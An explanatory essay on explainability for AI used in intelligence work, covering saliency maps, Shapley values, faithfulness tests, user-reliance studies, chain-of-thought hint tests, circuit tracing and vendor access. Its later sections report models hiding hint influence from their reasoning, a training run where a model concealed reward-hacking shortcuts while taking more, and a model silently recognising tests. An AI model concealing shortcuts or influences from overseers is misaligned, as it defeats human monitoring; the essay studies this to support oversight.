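A model is readable if a person can follow it from input to output. A program might flag a vehicle if it is more than twelve metres long, has at least four axles and stands within 200 metres of a road. An analyst can see why this program flagged a particular lorry, and that it will miss a launcher in the middle of a field. A neural network isn't readable in this sense. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, accept that a printout of its parameters and intermediate values comes from the decision process itself, but consider it useless for all but the most trivial problems.

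Developers who use neural networks therefore tend to compute explanations afterwards. A second program probes the network or analyses its internal values, then produces a heat map or a list of influential features. This explanation may fit the network's behaviour in the cases someone checked and still have little to do with how the network reached its answer. Sheh and Monteath warn that users may be unable to tell whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output.

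Records of data, design and versions matter most after something goes wrong. If an autonomous military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, as in Sheh and Monteath's example, the people in charge will want to know which parts of the image mattered. They will also want to know how training led to the mistake, because that may show where else the system will make it. Good training records might show how training led to the mistake, which a heat map can't do.

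*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation by Matt Turek of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, distinguishes several users. Developers use explanations to modify a system, service members use them to make decisions, commanders use them to justify what they did, and regulators want decisions that are defensible and comply with policy. In the launcher case, an analyst with two minutes wants to know whether to believe one flag. A tester wants to know what the detector relies on across thousands of tiles, and a commander needs to know when it is likely to be wrong. An inspector investigating a bad strike has the strictest requirement, because a plausible reconstruction of the detector's reasoning is useless if the real cause was something else. For such work, Sheh and Monteath urge extreme caution in using techniques that cannot supply the true reason, which include most neural networks.

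### Saliency maps and counterfactuals

A saliency map is a picture that shows how much each part of an input image affected the score. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as an input changes. A program runs the image through the network, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much the score would rise or fall if each pixel were very slightly brighter. It displays the pixels with the largest effect as bright spots. For a model with two inputs and the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂).

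The gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. If a score is already close to its maximum, brightening any one pixel may hardly move it, even when the pixel belongs to the decisive part of the image. The integrated gradients method addresses this by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM, also common, uses a late layer of the network, where pixels have been combined into larger patterns, and gives a coarser map. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. All of these methods show where the network was sensitive, but not what it responded to there. If the map highlights a lorry, the network could have responded to its axles, its shadow or its contrast with the ground.

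A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to differ for the result to change. The user first chooses the alternative result, such as "no flag", and the features that the program may alter. The program then searches for the input x′ closest to the original input x that gives this result. Someone then has to check that x′ could exist, because the search may return a tile with a few imperceptibly altered pixels, which changes the network's answer but doesn't help the analyst understand it.

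Suppose a tester edits one launcher tile, and the detector scores it 0.1 with neither a vehicle shape nor a nearby road, 0.5 with only the shape, 0.6 with only the road, and 0.9 with both. The threshold for a flag is 0.55. Erasing the road lowers the score to 0.5 and removes the flag, so the counterfactual is "no road, no flag", and the detector would miss this launcher in a field. Erasing the vehicle leaves a score of 0.6, so the detector would still report a launcher on the empty road.

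With a threshold of 0.7, erasing either the vehicle or the road would remove the flag, so the counterfactuals would no longer show a difference between them. The tester needs a different calculation to measure how much each feature contributed to the score.

### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised his formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are features and the winnings are the score. If N is the set of all n features, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present, the Shapley value of feature i is

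φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the amount that i adds to a set. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orders of adding features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average amount that a feature adds, taken over every order.

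With two features there are only two orders, and each has a weight of one half:

| Order | Shape adds | Road adds |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, then road | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Road, then shape | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The two values add up to 0.8, the whole rise in the score from 0.1 to 0.9, and the road accounts for more than half of it. Relying on the road can be reasonable, because heavy lorries need roads and a human analyst would also look for them. But a detector that relies on the road more than on the vehicle will fail when an enemy parks launchers in fields, and whoever is responsible for deploying it should know that.

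Shapley's formula is the only one that meets four fairness conditions. Two of these are that the shares add up to the total and that a feature gets nothing if it never changes the score. The conditions don't specify what it means for a feature to be absent. A tester who erases a road from an image has to replace it with something, and grass, bare earth and black pixels may all give different scores. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so programs usually group pixels into regions or sample only some combinations.

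Li, Yang and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology found a real version of the launcher problem in networks that identify ten types of military target in radar images. Their 2023 paper, *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, used images from MSTAR, a widely used American collection from the 1990s. They divided each image into the target, its radar shadow and the background, and used Shapley values to measure each region's contribution to the results of eight networks. All eight scored between 93% and 98% on the test images. The background's share of the contributions ranged from 27% to 50%, and it was highest in the network with the best test score, where the target supplied only 27%.

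The background has no bearing on a vehicle's type, but the collectors had imaged different types against slightly different ground. The test images came from similar scenes, so a network that had learned the ground could still pass. When Li and colleagues evened out the relative brightness of the backgrounds, the networks relied on them less, though the larger networks still used ground texture. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) uses two regions, target and background, as in the launcher example, and reports a background share of almost 56% in one network.

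### Checking whether an explanation is faithful

An analyst who sees a heat map highlighting a launcher will probably take it as evidence that the detector recognised the launcher. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* how weak that evidence can be. They first replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the map, which should change a great deal if it explains what the network has learned. They then shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

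Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that produces crisp pictures, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when the network was entirely random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and has learned nothing. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The values in its maps changed, but in one image people could still make out the bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network.

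Later work suggests the tests are less decisive than they first looked. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the tests' results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes when the images contain several objects and only one determines the label. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to programs that locate objects as well as classify them. Passing rules out only a gross failure, since a map can change with the network's parameters and still mark the wrong pixels.

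A more direct check is to remove what the explanation marks as important and see whether the score falls. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two versions: comprehensiveness, which is the drop in the score after removing the top features, and sufficiency, which is the drop after removing everything else. They can give opposite results. If a tile contains two launchers and the map marks only one, covering the marked launcher may barely lower the score because the other remains, so the map does badly on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the marked launcher may also barely lower the score, so the map does well on sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats such reversals as a practical problem for developers and auditors of explanations.

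The result of such a test also depends on how parts of the image are removed. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven saliency methods on a network that classifies breast scans in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They removed patches in order of supposed importance and tracked the network's confidence, so a lower average meant a more faithful map. When they painted the patches black, the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order scored 0.355. The test could not separate the best map from a random one, probably because black patches look like nothing in a real scan and disturb the network wherever they are. When they instead blocked the patches inside the network's calculation, the random order scored 0.512 and the two best methods 0.336. The network was only 57% accurate, so the ranking of methods may not hold for other networks. The problem with black patches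 probably does, including in tests of the launcher detector that paint over roads.

An explanation that misrepresents how a classifier reached its result can be worse than no explanation. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people tried to learn to predict a classifier's decisions. Those who saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of each image, but were unrelated to the classifier, predicted its decisions less well than those who saw no maps.

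### What DARPA's programme built and found

DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed to help end users understand, trust and manage AI systems, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*. Eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the programme included both because users need more explainable models, good ways of presenting explanations and some knowledge of what makes an explanation work.

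The planners expected explainability to come at the expense of accuracy, but some results were better than that. Turek reports that a Berkeley team improved a classifier by comparing the evidence behind each decision with the evidence it had used in training. Its accuracy at telling aircraft types apart rose from 87.5% to 88.9%. A Carnegie Mellon tool helped people find poisoned classifiers, in which an attacker has hidden a trigger that causes wrong answers. A person using the tool did better than the automated detectors of September 2020, which makes it relevant to an agency that buys its models from outside. Both results helped people who build or inspect systems rather than those who act on the output.

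Results for end users were harder to interpret. Radiologists who saw example images chosen to explain a program's diagnoses of collapsed lungs could predict the program's answers better than they could diagnose the condition. This shows that the examples conveyed how the program behaved, and that predicting a program's answer is different from knowing whether the answer is right.

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, most of them unsupervised and online. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes one study in which participants played a StarCraft II mini-game alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the helper after seeing explanations. They could choose when to use the helper, so they gained by learning its weaknesses. Turek reports that across the studies users preferred systems with explanations, that explanations improved performance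 only on tasks hard enough for them to help, and that the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. He also reports that explanations were more helpful when the AI was incorrect. DARPA had planned to test the teams on common problems but let them choose their own, so the programme produced no ranking of methods. The psychologists also did not manage to build the computational model of explanation that DARPA had wanted.

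### Whether explanations improve decisions

To use a fallible system well, a person must accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones. If the system is usually right, an explanation that only makes people agree with it more often will raise their overall accuracy, even if they get no better at catching its errors. Recent experiments therefore measure acceptance of correct answers and rejection of wrong ones separately, and most find that explanations increase agreement without helping people catch errors.

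In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced. An AI system gave advice that was correct for 75% of the cars, and half the participants also saw its written reasons. The reasons raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without the reasons and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The reasons raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but apparently only because people agreed more with a system that was usually right. The best-performing group decided correctly in only 66.9% of cases, so its members would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice.

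The same experiment tested a display that agencies might find attractive, which showed separate verdicts based on the photographs and the written specifications alongside the combined verdict. It made people more willing to accept the advice whether or not it was correct, and rejection of wrong advice fell from 41.9% to 35.8%. People treated agreement between the two verdicts as proof, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. A launcher display with separate verdicts for shape and surroundings could have the same effect.

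*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found in three studies that the task makes a large difference to whether explanations help. In the first, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing a heat map or written explanation. Only the explanation raised their confidence. In the second, 100 people worked on similar puzzles with an AI that was right 60% of the time, and neither heat maps nor written explanations significantly improved on the answer alone. In the third, 80 people answered verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test. Those who saw the AI's written reasoning got 72.5% right and corrected 47.5% of its errors, compared with 48.5% and 27.5% for those who saw only its answer.

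A likely reason is that readers can check a verbal argument line by line against the question, whereas a heat map on a visual puzzle gives them nothing to check. If so, an analyst would gain little from a bright patch over a forest clearing. A statement that the score depends mainly on the road would be more useful, because the analyst can look at the road. Even in the logic study, though, participants failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. (Whether a language model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer is a separate problem.)

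Other recent results are mostly similar. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance mainly when the AI was wrong, and did not meaningfully change accuracy. In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), volunteers checking the alignment of medical images were right 55% of the time alone, 71% with AI and 68% with AI plus explanations, yet they trusted the AI more when it came with explanations. A possible reason comes from *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), where explanation interfaces improved people's understanding and increased their trust, which partly accounted for their over-reliance.

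Experience with AI may change which explanation format misleads people more. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when the AI was wrong and disagreed with their first choice, participants without AI experience switched to its answer 73.3% of the time if given a text explanation. Participants with experience did so 36.9% of the time, and bar charts misled them more. Saliency maps may have helped the experts studied in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), whose accuracy was 81.7% with the maps and 75% without, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

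In the study closest to intelligence work, *The Devil You Don't Know*, Hood (2023) recruited 75 imagery analysts, of whom 47 finished, to count four-door cars in blurry satellite images with help from a supposed AI. Some saw only the AI's count, while others saw a table of statistics for six models and had to work out which model's count to prefer. The second group averaged 3.94 errors, against 6.06 for the first. But Hood had generated the AI's counts at random around the true answer, so the table could not have revealed how any system reached them, and the analysts who saw it did not rely on the advice measurably more. The table may have made them look harder at the images. In a second experiment, on finding errors in text, letting people choose their format also improved accuracy.

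These findings are hard to reconcile with DARPA's view that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. Explanations may help in those cases if users have time to learn a system's weaknesses, as the StarCraft players did, or can check the reasons given. But the newer evidence suggests that an agency should assume explanations don't help analysts catch errors when they review one flag after another, until it has measured an improvement with its own staff.

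### Readable models or proven accuracy

An agency could refuse to use models that need explanations computed afterwards if those explanations are sometimes unfaithful and often unhelpful. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, recommended this for high-stakes decisions in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She reasons that an explanation can't match the original model in every case, because if it did, the model would be unnecessary. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users don't know which ones. Rudin also argues that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate. Where the data consist of meaningful features, such as age and number of previous offences, short lists of rules have predicted reoffending about as well as a complicated commercial score.

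Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defended the opposite view the same year in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because it was effective. They have also harmed patients with treatments based on plausible theories. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, tested accuracy on a well-defined task should count for more than an explanation. Insisting on readable models could lead to deaths if those models make more mistakes.

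Rudin's case is strongest for data such as shipping records or payments, where an agency can try a readable model first and see whether it loses any accuracy. It is weaker for satellite images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Her group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, so an analyst using one to find launchers could see that it had matched a patch to the cab of a known launcher. But a neural network still calculates how similar the two patches are, and nobody can follow that calculation.

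London's comparison with medicine is also weaker in intelligence work. An enemy who learns how a detector works can move the launchers or build decoys, whereas a disease can't respond to a drug trial in this way. Doctors also usually find out whether a patient recovered, while an agency may never learn whether a flagged vehicle was a launcher. The radar networks that Li and colleagues examined did very well in tests even though they had learned to use the background. London could fairly answer that the test images came from the same scenes and that better tests would have exposed the problem. But somebody first had to suspect the background, and dividing the classifier's score among regions of the image is a good way to check whether it matters.

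Explanations of the launcher detector's results are more useful to testers than to analysts. The road's Shapley value of 0.45 gives testers a reason to collect images of launchers in open fields and of roads without launchers. The detector's error rate on those images should count for more than any heat map in the decision to deploy it.

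## Explaining what a language model says

The methods that explain a launcher detector require a single score. The language model that drafts the assessment produces a new set of scores for every token, and a 400-word draft has about 500 tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. A tester could compute a saliency map or Shapley values for one occurrence of the word "launcher". The result would show which parts of the prompt made the word likely there, but not why the draft concludes that a missile unit is preparing to fire, because no single number in the model's output represents that conclusion.

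Drafting is also more open-ended than classifying. The detector either flags a tile or doesn't, so a counterfactual shows what would have reversed that result. A draft could have been written in many other ways, often differing only in wording, so someone has to decide which differences count before a tester can ask what would have changed the result.

Unlike a detector, a language model can write an explanation of its own output, such as why a draft report calls a vehicle a launcher. The model generates this explanation in the same way as the draft, so the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Testers can check it by changing the inputs and seeing whether the answers change in a way that fits the stated reasons, or by examining the calculations inside the model.

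### Written reasoning and the planted hint

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token becomes input for the tokens after it, so the chain of thought can affect the answer, but the answer can also depend on factors that don't appear in it.

Researchers measure how often this happens by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, they assume that the hint caused the switch and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. The faithfulness rate is

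(switches to the hinted answer in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all switches to the hinted answer)

A model that switches its answer on 20 questions and acknowledges the hint on 5 of them has a rate of 25%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in 2025 Chen and colleagues found a rate of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The five kinds that added text to the question led a model to switch its answer in 10,276 cases. The model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and was not clearly higher for larger ones.

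The rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost double its 2025 result. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judging was more generous, and the supplier may have updated the model. The judge was a language model. A second procedure, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, the two procedures gave 53.9% and 97.3%. Some switches probably had nothing to do with the hint, since a model that changes its answer for another reason will sometimes pick the hinted option by chance. An agency comparing two suppliers' models would need to use the same hints and the same judge for both.

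Models most often acknowledged the kind of hint that an intelligence analyst is least likely to supply. They acknowledged a hint 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. Analysts' prompts often contain a senior officer's opinion or an earlier assessment. If last week's assessment called the vehicle a launcher, the model may repeat that judgment but cite only the new image.

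People who see only a model's final answer learn much less than people who also see its chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought and about 28.6% of their answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of its chains of thought and none of its answers. Young thinks that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Under either explanation, the agency needs to see the chain of thought.

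*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. For example, a hint might lead a model to look for arguments for answer C, and those arguments might then lead it to choose C. The chain of thought would describe the arguments accurately but omit why the model looked for them. *Thought Branches* (2025) investigates such cases by restarting a model from different points in its reasoning and comparing the answers. This can help distinguish one badly flawed step from a slight bias that builds up over many sentences.

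A chain of thought that omits a cause of the model's output leaves a serious gap for an inspector investigating a bad strike, but the omission may matter less to someone monitoring the model for problems. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that chains of thought can be highly informative for monitoring even when they are unfaithful.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

How informative a model's written reasoning is depends partly on training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task, such as writing code that passes a set of tests without solving the problem. The model could therefore reduce the penalty by writing less about shortcuts,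 without taking fewer of them.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.

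Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would be 126 at the end. The model would leave 46 of those unmentioned, up from 11, while the number it mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the model was getting worse.

The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall, though two runs can't show how large the effect would be in other models. Models may also leave shortcuts unmentioned for other reasons. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues' training led models to exploit hints more often, the models still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

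Google cited the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An agency that adapts a commercial model to its own work has the same reason to avoid such penalties. If it penalised sentences in which the drafting model deferred to a senior officer's opinion, the model might stop writing those sentences but still defer.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, thinks this makes it more urgent to inspect what happens inside the model.

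### Tracing an answer through the network

A model's internal activity is the numbers it computes to produce each token. A neuron is a unit that computes one of these numbers, called its activation. A feature is a pattern of activity, in one neuron or many, that corresponds to something people can recognise, such as Texas or a plural noun. Researchers use circuit tracing to look for the features that led to a particular output and the ways those features affected one another. Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes two papers on the method that Anthropic published in March 2025.

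One example from that work asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model can reach the answer, Austin, in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it may simply have memorised a link between the two cities. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced questions of this kind in an open-weight Llama model from Meta. In outline, the method works as follows:

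1. Choose a number, m, that represents the behaviour. It could be the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for another state's capital.
2. Run the model and estimate how much each neuron contributed to m. The estimate is the neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient of m with respect to it. To calculate the gradient, a program replaces the curved functions inside the network with straight-line approximations that hold for this one input.
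3. Keep the neurons with the largest contributions and work out how they influence one another. These neurons and their connections are the circuit.
4. Set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and run the model again. If m hardly changes, the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. Then do the reverse, setting the circuit to its average and leaving the rest alone.
5. Change the neurons that seem to represent an intermediate step, such as Texas, and see whether the answer changes as it should.

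The fourth step gives two measures. Write m(M) for the value of m in the whole model, m(C) for its value when only the circuit works normally, and m(∅) for its value when every neuron is at its average. Then

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Completeness is the same fraction with m(C) replaced by the value of m when only the neurons outside the circuit work normally. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If m is 5 for the whole model, 0 with every neuron set to its average, 4.5 with the circuit alone and 1 without the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.2. A completeness of 0.2 means that neurons outside the circuit can produce some of the behaviour without it.

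The fifth step is an intervention test, which checks whether changing the neurons' activity changes the answer. A neuron could be active whenever Texas comes up and still have no effect on the answer. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that mapped a city to its state, and changing their activity changed the model's output. If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, altering the intermediate step, Texas, should have made little difference.

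They measured circuits more fully on the simpler task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. For each version of the task, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

Both tasks have one-word answers that a researcher knows in advance. Explaining a whole intelligence assessment would mean tracing hundreds of tokens and somehow combining the results. A tester could more realistically trace one important word choice, such as whether the model writes "probably" or "possibly" before "a launcher". Comparing prompts with and without the senior officer's opinion might reveal which neurons carry its influence on that choice.

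### Whether individual neurons make sense

Until recently, most researchers doubted that individual neurons were worth studying. One well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to represent the first network's activity as a longer list of features, with only a few active at a time. This representation is approximate, so some of the original activity remains unexplained.

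Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, that researchers misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish the older view. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape common to both. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese language model, roughly 90% of neuron poles (a pole is the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used weaker tools on an older model. Cammarata warns that the new percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job.

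In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) later switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, however, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do mix unrelated roles.

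Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model responds to both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, which have little in common, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. Facts were more spread out. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

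*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Potts's objection is weaker now that the two November papers have supplied measurements. Hilton's is harder to answer, because researchers could describe what most neurons do and still not know how thousands of them combine to produce a judgment.

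The combinations of neurons also get larger as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active on each token to limit the rise in error to 2.9%. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, that number rose about twentyfold as the models got bigger, even though the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

Another method translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A description that omits too much makes the reconstruction worse. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that the model had sometimes identified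 a scenario as a test without stating this in its output. The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed such findings by independent methods. An agency would have to do the same, because the descriptions, like the model's own account, can be fluent but wrong.

### What an agency could certify, and with what access

A chain of thought can give an agency grounds for concern, but it can't rule out a problem. If the reasoning behind the launcher draft openly defers to the senior officer's opinion, a tester should investigate, but the opinion may have decided the matter even if the reasoning never mentions it. Today, an agency could plant opinions and old assessments in its own prompts, record how often a given version of the model acknowledged them when they changed its judgment, and certify that rate. Even a high rate would not establish that the reasons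 given for a particular draft were the real ones.

Internal methods can support narrower and firmer statements. An agency could use an intervention test to certify that a particular set of neurons affects a particular output on the prompts tested. It could also use neurons to search for problems. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had gone through further training. Nobody can yet certify every judgment in a long draft this way, let alone a whole model. Even a faithful account of how a model reached a judgment doesn't make the judgment true, because its truth depends on the reporting behind it.

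How much of this an agency can do depends on what the vendor grants:

| Access | What the agency can check |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | Whether a planted hint changes the answer |
| Full chain of thought | Whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint |
| Ability to restart the model partway through its reasoning | Which sentences shift the answer |
| Ability to read and change internal activity on the vendor's computers | Circuits and intervention tests, on prompts the vendor may see |
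| The weights (the model's learned parameters) and the code to run them | The same tests on classified prompts, on a version that stays fixed |
| Training records | Whether training penalised the written reasoning |

Vendors often show customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, so an agency would have to require the full text in its contract. The model's weights are harder to get, because anyone who copies them has the product. The vendor could run the agency's tests on the vendor's own computers, which would work for unclassified prompts. For classified prompts, the agency needs the model on its own network and the ability to read and alter the model's internal activity, so a sealed copy that only returns answers would not be enough.

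An open-weight model avoids this negotiation, and NSPM-11 allows agencies to start from one. Most published neuron work also uses open-weight models. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the labs knows whether the techniques apply to models with secret architectures, though some probably do. An agency buying a closed model should ask the vendor to demonstrate a circuit trace and an intervention test on that model before relying on either.

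Reading a vendor's own safety report is a poor substitute for testing the model. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing. The reviewers, who work for the evaluation group METR, expect different terms in future. Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps in the vendor's argument, but they can't plant a hint or switch off a neuron. An agency's contract should secure the right to do both, and to pass the results to its inspectors without the vendor's consent.

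## Stating sources and uncertainty in AI-assisted intelligence

A commander who receives the launcher assessment gets a few paragraphs of prose, probably without a heat map or a circuit trace, and has to work out from the text what the agency knows, how it knows it and how sure it is. US rules for writing such assessments are older than the language models that now help to write them. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, traces the rules to the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, after which Congress ordered common standards for intelligence analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) established the standards in 2007 and last approved them in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*.

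Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets the standards for stating sources and uncertainty. It doesn't mention AI, but it covers every analytic product, so a language model's draft has to meet the same standards as an analyst's.

### What Directive 203 demands

Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, including the age of the information and the chance that an enemy is deceiving them. For the launcher assessment, this means stating when the satellite image was taken, that a detector flagged it, and how often that detector is wrong on similar ground. McMahon thinks the word "methodologies" is broad enough to cover a statement of what an AI tool contributed. But he adds that analysts may not know what it contributed, because a program may have translated, sorted or filtered the material before it reached them.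 They therefore depend on someone earlier in the process having kept a record.

The directive separates two kinds of uncertainty. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, and analysts must express it in fixed terms. For example, "very unlikely" means 5–20%, "roughly even chance" means 45–55%, and "likely" means 55–80%. Confidence reflects how well supported a judgment is, including by the quantity and quality of its sources. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. To prevent confusion, the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Software often uses "confidence" in a third sense, to label a detector's score, and an analyst who copies that label into an assessment will mislead readers.

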